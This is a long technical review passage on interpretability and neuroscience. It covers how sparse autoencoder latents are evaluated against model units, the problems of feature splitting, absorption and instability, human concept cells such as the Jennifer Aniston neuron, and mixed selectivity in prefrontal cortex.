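Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared sparse autoencoder latents with Gemma-2-2B's own units. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units and the 80 latents with the highest average activation. About 38% of the listed units were on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the listed latents from a dictionary of 16,000.

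They also measured how well a unit's activation distinguishes concepts. The score is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for the model's own units, 0.621 for the 16,000 latents and 0.680 for a dictionary of 65,000 latents.

A unit can score highly while responding to several concepts. For example, a unit that always responds with 1 to sport, 2 to business and 3 to science separates the three perfectly. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, but someone who sees only that it is active learns very little. Sparse units also have an advantage, because any unit active for only one category automatically scores 1, even if it was active only a few times.

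Making the latents sparser usually raised the score, but not always. In a 2025 version of the study, Fereidouni and colleagues reduced the number of active latents from 116 to 55 on a set of film reviews, and the score fell by 18%. Sparser dictionaries usually made the model worse at classifying the texts.

### Splitting and absorption

Much of the extra room in a larger dictionary goes to finer versions of features the smaller one already had, rather than to new ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for punctuation that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Each is easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has a unit for punctuation, which the model may well use as a single concept. They cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary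 doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent anything new.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains but stops responding to some examples of its concept. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

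The L1 penalty is lower when a single latent stands for features that occur together. Suppose "Lily" activates two features of strength 1 whose directions are at right angles, one for female words and one for the name itself. With a latent for each, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single latent and switches the female latent off for this word. For the same reason, it favours a latent for "red triangle" over separate ones for "red" and "triangle", even if the network represents colour and shape independently.

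Bussmann and colleagues' remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has to reconstruct the activations several times, first with only a few latents, then with progressively larger groups up to the full dictionary. The first group is too small to include a latent for "Lily", so the latent for female words has to activate on that word too. On Gemma-2-2B, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, while the dictionary explained about two percentage points less of the variance. Most absorption therefore comes from the training objective, not from limited capacity. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design also reduces splitting but doesn't solve all the problems of sparse autoencoders.

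### Different dictionaries from the same network

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same network can produce different latents, which suggests that the latents are not simply the network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

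The latents that recur seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that these stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. Suppose a feature varies in two dimensions, like a position on a map. One run may describe it by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and south-east. No latent from one run matches a latent from the other, although both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data with known features, where the plane was recoverable but the individual latents were not. A search for single-concept units has no unique answer for such a feature, because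 it has no natural axes.

### Curved features

Some language models represent the days of the week as points arranged roughly in a circle. Two numbers are enough to specify a position on a circle, but a sparse autoencoder tends to use many more latents, each covering a short stretch of it.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with autoencoders trained on an ordinary circle, where the penalty is again the reason. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the latents point in evenly spaced directions. Reconstructing a point exactly takes an activation of 1 if the point lies on a latent's direction. A point between two latents requires both, and their activations add up to more than 1. The average total is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. Each additional latent lowers the loss a little, so a large dictionary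 may use many latents on one curve and have fewer left for other features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the same thing for real weekdays, with separate latents selective for each day. A latent for Tuesday does very well on most of the first section's tests for monosemanticity. But the list of latents doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. That order is in the angles between the latents' directions, so a reader has to study the latents together to see it. If the network finds the day after tomorrow by moving a fixed distance around the curve, describing this one operation in terms of latents would take seven separate rules.

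### Comparison with random directions

A dictionary can score well on the usual tests without containing the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The problem is hard because there are 32 features per dimension, but TopK's success in the first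 case shows that the other designs could have done far better with the same number of latents.

The true concepts behind real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary trained dictionaries with deliberately restricted ones. In the most widely quoted comparison, each latent's direction in the restricted dictionary starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, automatic descriptions predicted the activations of these latents with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary dictionary. The restricted dictionary did equally well on causal edits, such as making the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

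Despite this handicap, each latent can still move a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when the latent is active, has no restrictions.

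Dictionaries with fixed random directions did clearly worse on most tests. They explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal edits instead of about 0.73. They matched ordinary dictionaries on one test, which measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as a programming language. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features. The other tests retain some value. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

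### The most active latents

Averaging over a whole dictionary gives a latent that is almost never active the same weight as one that is used in most explanations. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) therefore ranked latents by dominance, their average share of the total activation. They examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders from seven families.

A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent. Another model then used the description to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they activate the latent. The ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 16.7% (one in six) for guessing.

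The difference is small, and 35% of the autoencoders didn't show it. It was larger in some designs, such as BatchTopK, where accuracy rose from 61.5% for the most dominant quarter of latents to 69.9% for the least dominant. Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in artificial data with known concepts, where they could check directly whether each latent stayed within one concept. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because dominant latents stand for broad concepts that are hard to describe in a sentence.

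Dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate one another. In one dictionary, a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" were active 316 and 57 times separately but only 7 times together. They add similar directions to the reconstruction, with a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same test word more likely. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. Each latent has a clear description of when it is active, but the descriptions don't show that the latents have nearly the same effect. Someone who used only one latent to count how often the model uses this direction would miss the cases where the other is active instead.

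### Splitting neurons without changing the output

Reconstruction error is avoidable if one divides up the network's own weights instead of training a dictionary. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this for one unit at a time:

1. Collect the image regions that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each region, calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, and group regions with similar contributions.
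3. Create a subunit for each group. Give each incoming weight to the subunits whose groups rely on it most, or divide it equally among all of them if no group stands out.
4. Add the subunits together to get the original unit's value before its nonlinearity.

Suppose a unit responds to both dogs and violins. Its input weights are 0.8 from a unit for fur, 0.6 from a unit for strings and 0.2 from a unit for the colour brown. When it is split into two subunits, the dog subunit gets the 0.8, the violin subunit gets the 0.6, and each gets 0.1 for brown. If a dog activates the fur unit at 1 and the brown unit at 0.5, the subunits give 0.85 and 0.05, which add up to the original unit's 0.9.

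Even a random division of the weights would preserve the output, so the test is whether the subunits are more coherent than the units they came from. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on DINOv2, an image model. In the table, accuracy is the model's accuracy when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones, and coherence is the similarity among the 100 images that most activate a unit. Every method except the one in the first row uses about eight times as many units as the original layer.

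| Method | Accuracy | Variance explained | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 84.3% | 100% | 36.2 |
| Standard autoencoder, 2023 design | 77.6% | 47.8% | 19.3 |
| TopK autoencoder | 82.2% | 88.6% | 47.6 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 82.1% | 88.7% | 52.1 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 82.9% | 90.3% | 56.9 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 84.3% | 99.97% | 22.6 |
| DUNE | 84.3% | 100% | 64.9 |

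The better autoencoders lowered the model's accuracy by one or two points. The JumpReLU autoencoder avoided that loss, but its latents were less coherent than the original units. DUNE had the most coherent units and did not reduce accuracy. Its lead was smaller on how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all images, with a score of 34.1 against 33.0 for the best autoencoder. Repeating DUNE's division of the same data also gave more similar results than retraining any of the autoencoders.

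Part of DUNE's advantage comes from its input. The autoencoders had to separate concepts using the layer's own 768 values, after fur and strings had already been added together. DUNE uses the 3,072 values that feed into the layer, where the two may still be separate. But if a single upstream unit responds to both fur and strings, no division of the weights will separate them.

The divided model takes only slightly longer to run than one with a standard autoencoder, so the main difficulty is interpreting it. There are about eight times as many units to examine, and some duplicate one another because DUNE divides each neuron independently. Each input also activates most subunits, but only a small set of an autoencoder's latents. Some subunit activations are negative, so they can cancel positive ones. If the dog subunit gives 3 and the violin subunit gives −2.5, the rest of the network receives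 only 0.5. Looking at the dog subunit alone would then give a misleading impression of what the rest of the network responds to. So far, DUNE also works only on linear layers and the simplest kind of convolution, not on attention.

DUNE adds a neuron's subunits back together before the nonlinearity, so the next layer still receives one number for both dogs and violins. DUNE therefore doesn't give the network single-concept units to compute with. When Kong and colleagues split neurons, each copy kept its own nonlinearity and they retrained the network, so later layers could use the copies separately.

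## Concept cells in the human brain

Some cells in the human brain, called concept cells, respond to one particular person or place in photographs, drawings and writing. Neuroscientists found them in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and that people need to form new memories of events. Nobody trained these cells to be selective, so they may help explain when a code with nearly one concept per cell is worth having.

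### How researchers record single cells

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, but to locate it they may first have to implant electrodes deep in the brain and wait for several seizures, which can take from a few days to two weeks. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, explain how these electrodes let researchers record single cells. Nine wires, each 0.04 mm thick, run through a hollow electrode and stick out a few millimetres beyond its tip. Eight of them pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby cells, and the ninth is a reference. Doctors choose where to place the electrodes for medical reasons only. The patients are awake, so they can look at pictures, answer questions and say what they remember.

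A wire often picks up spikes from several cells at once, and software separates them by shape. In one 16-minute recording, a wire in the hippocampus detected 17,439 spikes. About 1% came from a cell that fired for a picture of the Taj Mahal and was nearly silent otherwise. Its response was invisible in the unsorted data. When the software cannot separate the cells, researchers analyse their combined activity, which makes it harder to tell what each one responds to.

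### Photographs, drawings and names

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, tested eight patients in 21 sessions. They showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, repeating each picture six times. A few hours later, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had activated a cell.

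They recorded 343 single cells and 650 groups whose individual cells they could not tell apart. Of these 993 cells and groups, 132 responded clearly to at least one picture, and each of those responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average.

The researchers tested whether a signal responded to a person, and not just to certain photographs, by measuring how well its strength separated all the pictures of that person from all the other pictures. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fifty-one signals scored higher for pictures of one subject than for any of 99 random groups of pictures, with a median score of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

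The best-known cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of the 80 other pictures. It scored a perfect 1, but it did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which were counted as pictures of something else. Counting them as pictures of Aniston would lower the cell's recall but not its precision.

Another cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman costume and her written name, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. A face and a string of letters have no obvious visual feature in common, so the cell must respond to something more abstract. Of the 132 responsive signals, only eight responded to both pictures of a person or object and the written name.

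One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A group of cells in the patient's hippocampus responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Someone who didn't know about the mistake might have concluded that the cells stood for two buildings.

### Why they are not grandmother cells

A grandmother cell, in the strictest sense, would be the only cell for its concept and stand for nothing else. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga credits the name to Jerome Lettvin and compares the idea with earlier and later proposals by William James, Jerzy Konorski and Horace Barlow. According to *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), science writers quickly linked the newly discovered concept cells to grandmother cells, but the discoverers did not.

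Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that each cell responds to only one person or object. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two. The patients saw only a tiny fraction of the things they could recognise, so the other cells might also have responded to more. And if each cell responded to only one thing, the researchers would have been very lucky to find the right picture for so many cells in half an hour.

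The eight double responses are weak evidence, because six of them came from groups of cells, in which a different cell may have responded to each person. The number of responsive signals is much stronger evidence. In a typical session, researchers record about 42 signals while showing 88 pictures, and about eight of the signals respond. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons. If each concept had only one cell, only 88 of those neurons would respond to the pictures, and researchers would find one of them about once in 270,000 sessions.

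### How many cells per concept, and how many concepts per cell

A concept could still have many cells that stand only for it. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) therefore used 1,425 signals from 11 patients to estimate both the number of cells per concept and the number of concepts per cell.

Let a be the fraction of all concepts to which a cell responds. The chance that the cell responds to none of s pictures is (1 − a)ˢ. With n cells, a session should on average contain

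n(1 − (1 − a)ˢ) responsive cells and

s(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) pictures that activate at least one cell.

Waydo and colleagues first treated every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate a from the number of pictures that produced a response in each of 34 sessions. The mean estimate was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. When they also counted weaker responses, these figures rose to 1.2% and 0.70%. They concluded that a probably lies between 0.2% and 1%.

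Multiplying a by a billion gives the number of cells per concept, and multiplying it by the number of concepts a person knows gives the concepts per cell. Waydo and colleagues assumed that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. With a = 0.54%, this means about 5 million cells per concept and 50 to 150 concepts per cell. The review by Rey and colleagues cites the same work for a figure below a million cells per concept, which does not match the 5 million calculated here. The table uses 20,000 concepts.

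| Fraction of concepts a cell responds to | Cells per concept | Concepts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (dense code) | 500 million | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 200 |
| 0.54% (mean estimate) | 5.4 million | 108 |
| 0.23% (most likely value) | 2.3 million | 46 |
| 0.0125% (if most cells are silent) | 125,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.005% (one concept per cell) | 50,000 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that cells either respond or don't, that they respond independently, that they all have the same a, and that they all help to represent objects. The third assumption looks doubtful. At 0.54%, the formulas predict that a typical session will have 15.9 responsive cells and 17.9 pictures that activate a cell. The real sessions had nearly as many such pictures (16.4) but only about half as many responsive cells (7.9), which suggests that some cells respond to many more concepts than others, or that some have another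 function.

Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper limit. The pictures showed familiar people and places, which probably activate more cells than unfamiliar ones do. Some signals may also have each come from several cells, as in the 2005 experiment. The largest bias may come from silent cells. An electrode in the hippocampus can have up to 140 cells within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five of them. If three of every 130 cells produced all the responses and the others responded to nothing, *a* would fall to about 0.0125%, as in the fifth row.

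Even then, over a hundred thousand cells would respond to each concept, so we can safely conclude that each concept has many cells. We can be less certain that each cell responds to many concepts, because with so many silent cells the average would be only 2.5 concepts per cell, and that figure also depends on how many concepts the region represents. Waydo and colleagues acknowledge that the cells might signal that something is recent or familiar. The region might then represent only a few hundred things at a time, and each cell might respond to just one or a few of them.

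### Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow

One cell responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in the television series *Friends*. The cell might stand for a single broader concept, for two unrelated people, or for an association between them.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, favour the explanation that the cell's response reflects an association the patient had formed through experience. The cell did not respond to other actors from the series, so "the cast of *Friends*" is not a good description of what activates it.

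Coincidence is hard to rule out for a single cell. If a cell's concepts were chosen at random and a = 0.54%, a cell for Aniston would have about one chance in 185 of also responding to Kudrow. But researchers have tested many cells with many pictures, and it is easy to find a link between two celebrities after the fact. Other cells responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, or to both aeroplanes and Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* Not every pair has such a link, though. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) mentions an early experiment in which a few cells responded to both words and unrelated faces.

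A more convincing test is to create an association and see whether the cell changes. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried paired a picture that activated a cell with one that did not. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that cells could start responding to both pictures within hours. In about half of cases, the new response was as fast as the original one, which suggests that the second picture activated the cell directly, without first reminding the patient of the other picture.

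Cao and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, that some cells in this region respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that Cao and colleagues showed each picture only once and accepted weak responses. They add that the cells responded after 438 milliseconds, much later than visual recognition occurs. Quian Quiroga co-discovered concept cells, so he is not neutral. Shared visual features might explain why a cell responds to two actresses, but not why one responds to Leslie Nielsen and an aeroplane.

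### Task and context

A concept cell can also respond to an unrelated picture because of what the patient is thinking about. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues recorded 2,512 neurons in 12 patients for *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021). The patients read a question such as "Bigger?", saw two pictures in turn, and chose the one that answered it.

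The researchers identified 61 concept neurons, each of which responded to one of four pictures and to its name in a question. One neuron responded to a tie. It did not normally respond to a strawberry, but it did when the patient had just seen the tie and had to compare the two. Thirty-three of the 61 neurons responded to other pictures in this way, about 400 milliseconds later than they responded to their usual pictures.

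The extra responses disappeared when the patients only had to count red crosses between the pictures, when they had to compare each picture with a third object from the question, and when the question was about the pictures' brightness. The extra responses probably occurred because the patients thought of the tie again while looking at the strawberry. A researcher who considered only the picture on the screen would call this neuron polysemantic, although it may have signalled the same concept throughout. However, the experiment used only four pictures, so it cannot show how many other concepts these neurons respond to.

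Donoghue and colleagues recorded the same 1,173 neurons in five patients during two different tasks. In one, the patients watched for repeated pictures. In the other, they moved around a virtual beach and opened a series of treasure chests. In the first task, 69 neurons responded to pictures of objects. Seventeen of these also responded to a chest's position in the series, compared with about nine expected by chance. For pictures of faces, the overlap was close to chance.

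But these 69 neurons responded to pictures in general, not to particular people or objects, so the result doesn't show that a cell for Jennifer Aniston takes on a different meaning in another task. Donoghue and colleagues also distinguish this result from mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to several variables within the same task.

Quian Quiroga's group tested context more directly in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025). They usually chose two people, at least one of whom activated a recorded cell, and put each of them into two short stories. In one story, the patient meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Nine patients learned and retold the stories 10 to 15 times.

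While the patients learned the stories, 33 signals distinguished between the two people, and only one of these also distinguished between two stories about the same person. The researchers could check 22 of the 33 signals during retelling, and none distinguished between the stories. A decoder that used every signal in a session identified the person 84% of the time during learning, but the story only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for either.

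This is surprising, because cells in the hippocampus of rodents and monkeys often change their responses with context. The method may have missed some context effects, because the researchers selected people who activated cells but did not select stories in the same way. If cells for particular stories are rare, the researchers could have missed them. Other researchers have reported human cells that are active for particular remembered episodes. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that those experiments compared learning and recall only once per episode, and that the patients may have thought of the same concept both times.

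Responses to a word seem to depend on context. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026) found in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* that they reflect the words before it. This is compatible with stable concept cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga mention cells that respond to particular people and to pronouns that refer to them. Since "she" means different people in different sentences, a cell that always stands for one person should respond to "she" only when it refers to that person.

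### Fast memories with little interference

The leading explanation for concept cells is that they help people remember events, which requires linking unrelated things quickly. Suppose someone meets Anna in a café. The brain could store this by strengthening the connections between the cells for Anna and the cells for the café, so that later, thinking of one activates the cells for the other.

In a dense code, where each person activates half of all cells, a second friend named Ben would activate about half of Anna's cells and might wrongly trigger the memory of the café. If each concept activates a random 0.54% of cells, Ben activates only about one in 185 of Anna's cells. The brain can then make large changes after a single event without disturbing many other memories. Waydo and colleagues note that theorists have also linked sparseness to how many memories a network of this kind can store.

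Some evidence supports the link with memory. Rey and colleagues report that cells responded to researchers the patients had first met after entering hospital. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) found signs of sparse coding only in the hippocampus, and only for items that raised a cell's firing when patients first saw them and that the patients later remembered.

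The low-interference argument applies to unrelated concepts. For associated ones, such as Aniston and Kudrow, Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that overlapping groups of cells store the association. The groups could not overlap if each cell stood for only one concept.

They contrast these arbitrary links with general knowledge in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where the code is more distributed and often reflects categories, such as fruit (apples and bananas) or food (fruit and meat). Some cells in the neocortex respond to faces in general, and others to outdoor scenes. Waydo and colleagues note that cells in one part of the monkey's visual cortex respond to about a third of test pictures. That is roughly 60 times their mean estimate for the human medial temporal lobe.

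Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020) that a full memory needs both kinds of code. Concept cells could identify Anna and the café, while the neocortex supplies what they looked and sounded like.

The contrast is less clear in the recordings. Neuroscientists have few single-cell recordings from the anterior temporal lobe, which probably combines different kinds of knowledge about a concept, so the evidence there comes mostly from brain scans and brain damage. There are also signs of distributed coding in the hippocampus. In *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025), about 72 to 80% of neurons contributed to decoding a picture's category at one stage of a memory task. This doesn't rule out concept cells, because a cell that responds to one particular dog would also help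 a decoder recognise animals.

### When selective cells are worth having

If Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 50 to 150 concepts per cell is right, concepts share cells in the medial temporal lobe. A shortage of cells does not seem to be the reason, since a billion cells divided among 20,000 concepts would leave 50,000 cells for each. The need to store associations may be one reason, and the region may also represent far more than 20,000 things.

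Personal relevance seems to affect how many cells respond to a concept. Pictures of relatives and of the researchers were the most likely to activate a cell, followed by those of celebrities and then strangers. One cell responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton a month before their wedding, when they were constantly in the news. Similarly, in Scherlis and colleagues' model, more important features receive more capacity.

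A selective code may save energy by keeping most cells silent. Beyond that, it seems most useful when a brain has to link particular things after a single experience and keep those links separate. It is less useful when similar things call for similar responses. If the brain used entirely separate cells for apples and bananas, it might have to learn separately that each is good to eat.

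## Brain cells that respond to combinations

In many parts of the brain, a cell responds to several aspects of a task at once, and its response to one aspect depends on the others. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. A cell has pure selectivity if it responds to only one aspect, such as the loudness of a sound. Mixed cells are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people and monkeys follow rules and make decisions. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) argues that a brain made only of highly specialised cells could learn just a few simple tasks.

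They point out that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could serve only one task, two or three tasks would use up the region's cells. This is good evidence that tasks share cells, but a cell could serve many tasks and still track a single variable in each. Their main argument is about combining variables within one task.

### Two variables and three cells

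Suppose cell A outputs 1 when a sound is loud and 0 when it is quiet, and cell B outputs 1 when a light is bright and 0 when it is dim. A later cell, the readout, fires if a weighted sum of the two values is above a threshold. The sound and the light can combine in four ways, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for when to fire.

With suitable weights and a suitable threshold, the readout can implement 14 of these rules. For example, with both weights at 1, it fires for "loud or bright" if the threshold is 0.5 and for "loud and bright" if the threshold is 1.5. It cannot implement exclusive-or, which requires firing when the input is loud or bright but not both, or the opposite rule, which requires firing when the input is both or neither.

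Suppose the weights are u and v and the threshold is t. The readout fires for a loud sound alone only if u > t, and for a bright light alone only if v > t. It stays silent when neither is present only if t ≥ 0. Together, these conditions give u + v > 2t ≥ t, so the readout also fires when both are present. A readout from separate colour and shape units has the same problem if it must respond only to black circles and white triangles.

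With an added cell C that gives 1 only when the sound is loud and the light is bright, the sum A + B − 2C follows the exclusive-or rule.

| Situation | A | B | C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loud, dim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet, bright | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loud, bright | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All 16 rules are now available, because the threshold determines what happens in the first situation, and the weights on A, B and C can then be set one at a time to determine what happens in the other three.

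### Whether the third cell stands for one concept

Cell C responds to a combination, so a neuroscientist would call it mixed. But it also has a single clear meaning, "loud sound with bright light", just as an artificial unit can stand for "French poem". Described this way, all three cells are single-concept units, and the readout has lost nothing.

A third cell with no obvious meaning would work equally well. Suppose it fires at a rate of 3 in the first situation, 7 in the second, 5 in the third and 2 in the fourth. The readout can recover the combination from the three cells, because (3 + 4A + 2B − C)/7 is 1 when both loudness and brightness are present and 0 otherwise. The third cell is useful because the effects of loudness and brightness on its firing rate don't add. Loudness alone raises the rate by 4 and brightness alone raises it by 2, so if the effects added, the cell would fire at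 9 in the fourth situation. A cell whose effects add has linear mixed selectivity, and it gives the readout no information that A and B don't already provide.

Mixed cells don't reduce the number of cells needed for complete flexibility. With n on/off variables there are 2ⁿ situations, and a readout needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 cells to be able to follow every rule, whatever those cells respond to. One cell for each variable and one for each combination of variables makes exactly that many, or 1,023 for ten variables. The readout can therefore be completely flexible when each cell responds to just one variable or one combination, but not when every cell is limited to a single variable.

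The advantage of unnamed mixtures is that nothing has to choose the combinations in advance. Fusi and colleagues note that a layer of nonlinear cells with random connections is very efficient at producing mixed selectivity. Wiring in the fruit fly's smell system suggests that some brains use random connections in this way.

### What pure cells cannot do in one step

With only two variables, pure cells miss just two rules. The proportion they miss grows quickly as variables are added.

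| On/off variables | Possible rules | Rules available from pure cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| 3 | 256 | 104 (41%) |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 (3%) |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 94,572 (0.002%) |

Fusi and colleagues describe the limit in terms of dimensionality, which is the number of axes needed to locate all the patterns of activity that a population produces, plus one for the threshold. Two variables with k values each produce k² situations, but pure cells provide at most 2k − 1 dimensions. If each variable has ten values, that is 19 dimensions for 100 situations.

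Pure cells still carry all the information, and an extra layer could compute the missing combinations from them, as an artificial network can. Fusi and colleagues use a linear readout as a conservative standard for what a single later cell can do. They draw a comparison with the retina, which contains all the information needed for sight but not in a form that a simple circuit can use. A real cell may be able to do more than a weighted sum, because its branches can also combine inputs nonlinearly. Pure cells therefore require some additional computation, and the amount depends on what the next cells can do by themselves.

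### Two objects and two tasks

The best-known evidence that the brain uses these extra dimensions comes from an experiment that Rigotti, Miller, Fusi and others published in 2013. Two monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. In one version of the task, they then saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched. In the other, they saw three objects and had to look at the two they remembered, in the original order. There were four choices for the first object, three remaining choices for the second and two versions of the task, which makes 24 situations.

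Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex. To estimate the dimensionality, they divided the 24 situations into two groups, trained a linear readout to tell the groups apart on some trials, and tested it on others. They needed new trials for the test because random noise can make almost any two groups look separable in the training trials. They estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible divisions a readout could learn, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality.

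During the delay after the second object, the estimate reached the maximum of 24. Simulated pure cells with the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8. This agrees with the counting argument, since pure cells can provide at most one dimension for the task, three for each object and one for the threshold.

The researchers had not recorded all the cells at the same time, so they combined trials from different sessions. To estimate what a larger population could do, they also created artificial cells by relabelling objects, for example treating a cell's response to object A as its response to object B. These estimates assume that unrecorded cells resemble the recorded ones.

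A population with one combination cell like C for each of the 24 situations would also have the maximum dimensionality. But Rigotti and colleagues found that most cells were active in many situations and that the most selective ones contributed little to the result, so these monkeys' flexibility did not come from cells like C.

### When the monkeys made mistakes

In the recall version, Rigotti and colleagues compared correct trials with errors, using the 121 cells for which they had enough of both. The dimensionality of the cells' activity across the 12 situations was close to 12 on correct trials but much lower on errors. A decoder could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten the objects.

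Rigotti and colleagues then separated each cell's response into a part that adds up the effects of the variables and a part that depends on their combination. The difference between correct trials and errors remained when they removed the additive part, but disappeared when they removed the combination part.

This is what we would expect if the monkeys relied on mixed responses to choose where to look, but it doesn't prove that losing those responses caused the errors. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that signals unrelated to the task may have become more variable on error trials. If so, a distracted monkey might both make mistakes and show less consistent mixing. Fusi and colleagues mention an experiment in which a moderate dose of amphetamine made the high-dimensional parts of prefrontal activity easier to separate, while a higher dose reversed the effect. That is closer to a causal test,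 but amphetamine changes much else in the brain.

### Learning from a few examples

A code that can support any rule doesn't indicate which rule is likely. Suppose the brain has four cells, one for each combination of loud or quiet sound and bright or dim light, and an animal is trained only in dim light to respond to loud sounds. Only the two cells for dim light are active during training. When the light becomes bright, the other two cells become active instead, and the readout hasn't been trained on them. If each cell responded to only sound or only light, the readout could use the loudness cell in bright light without more training.

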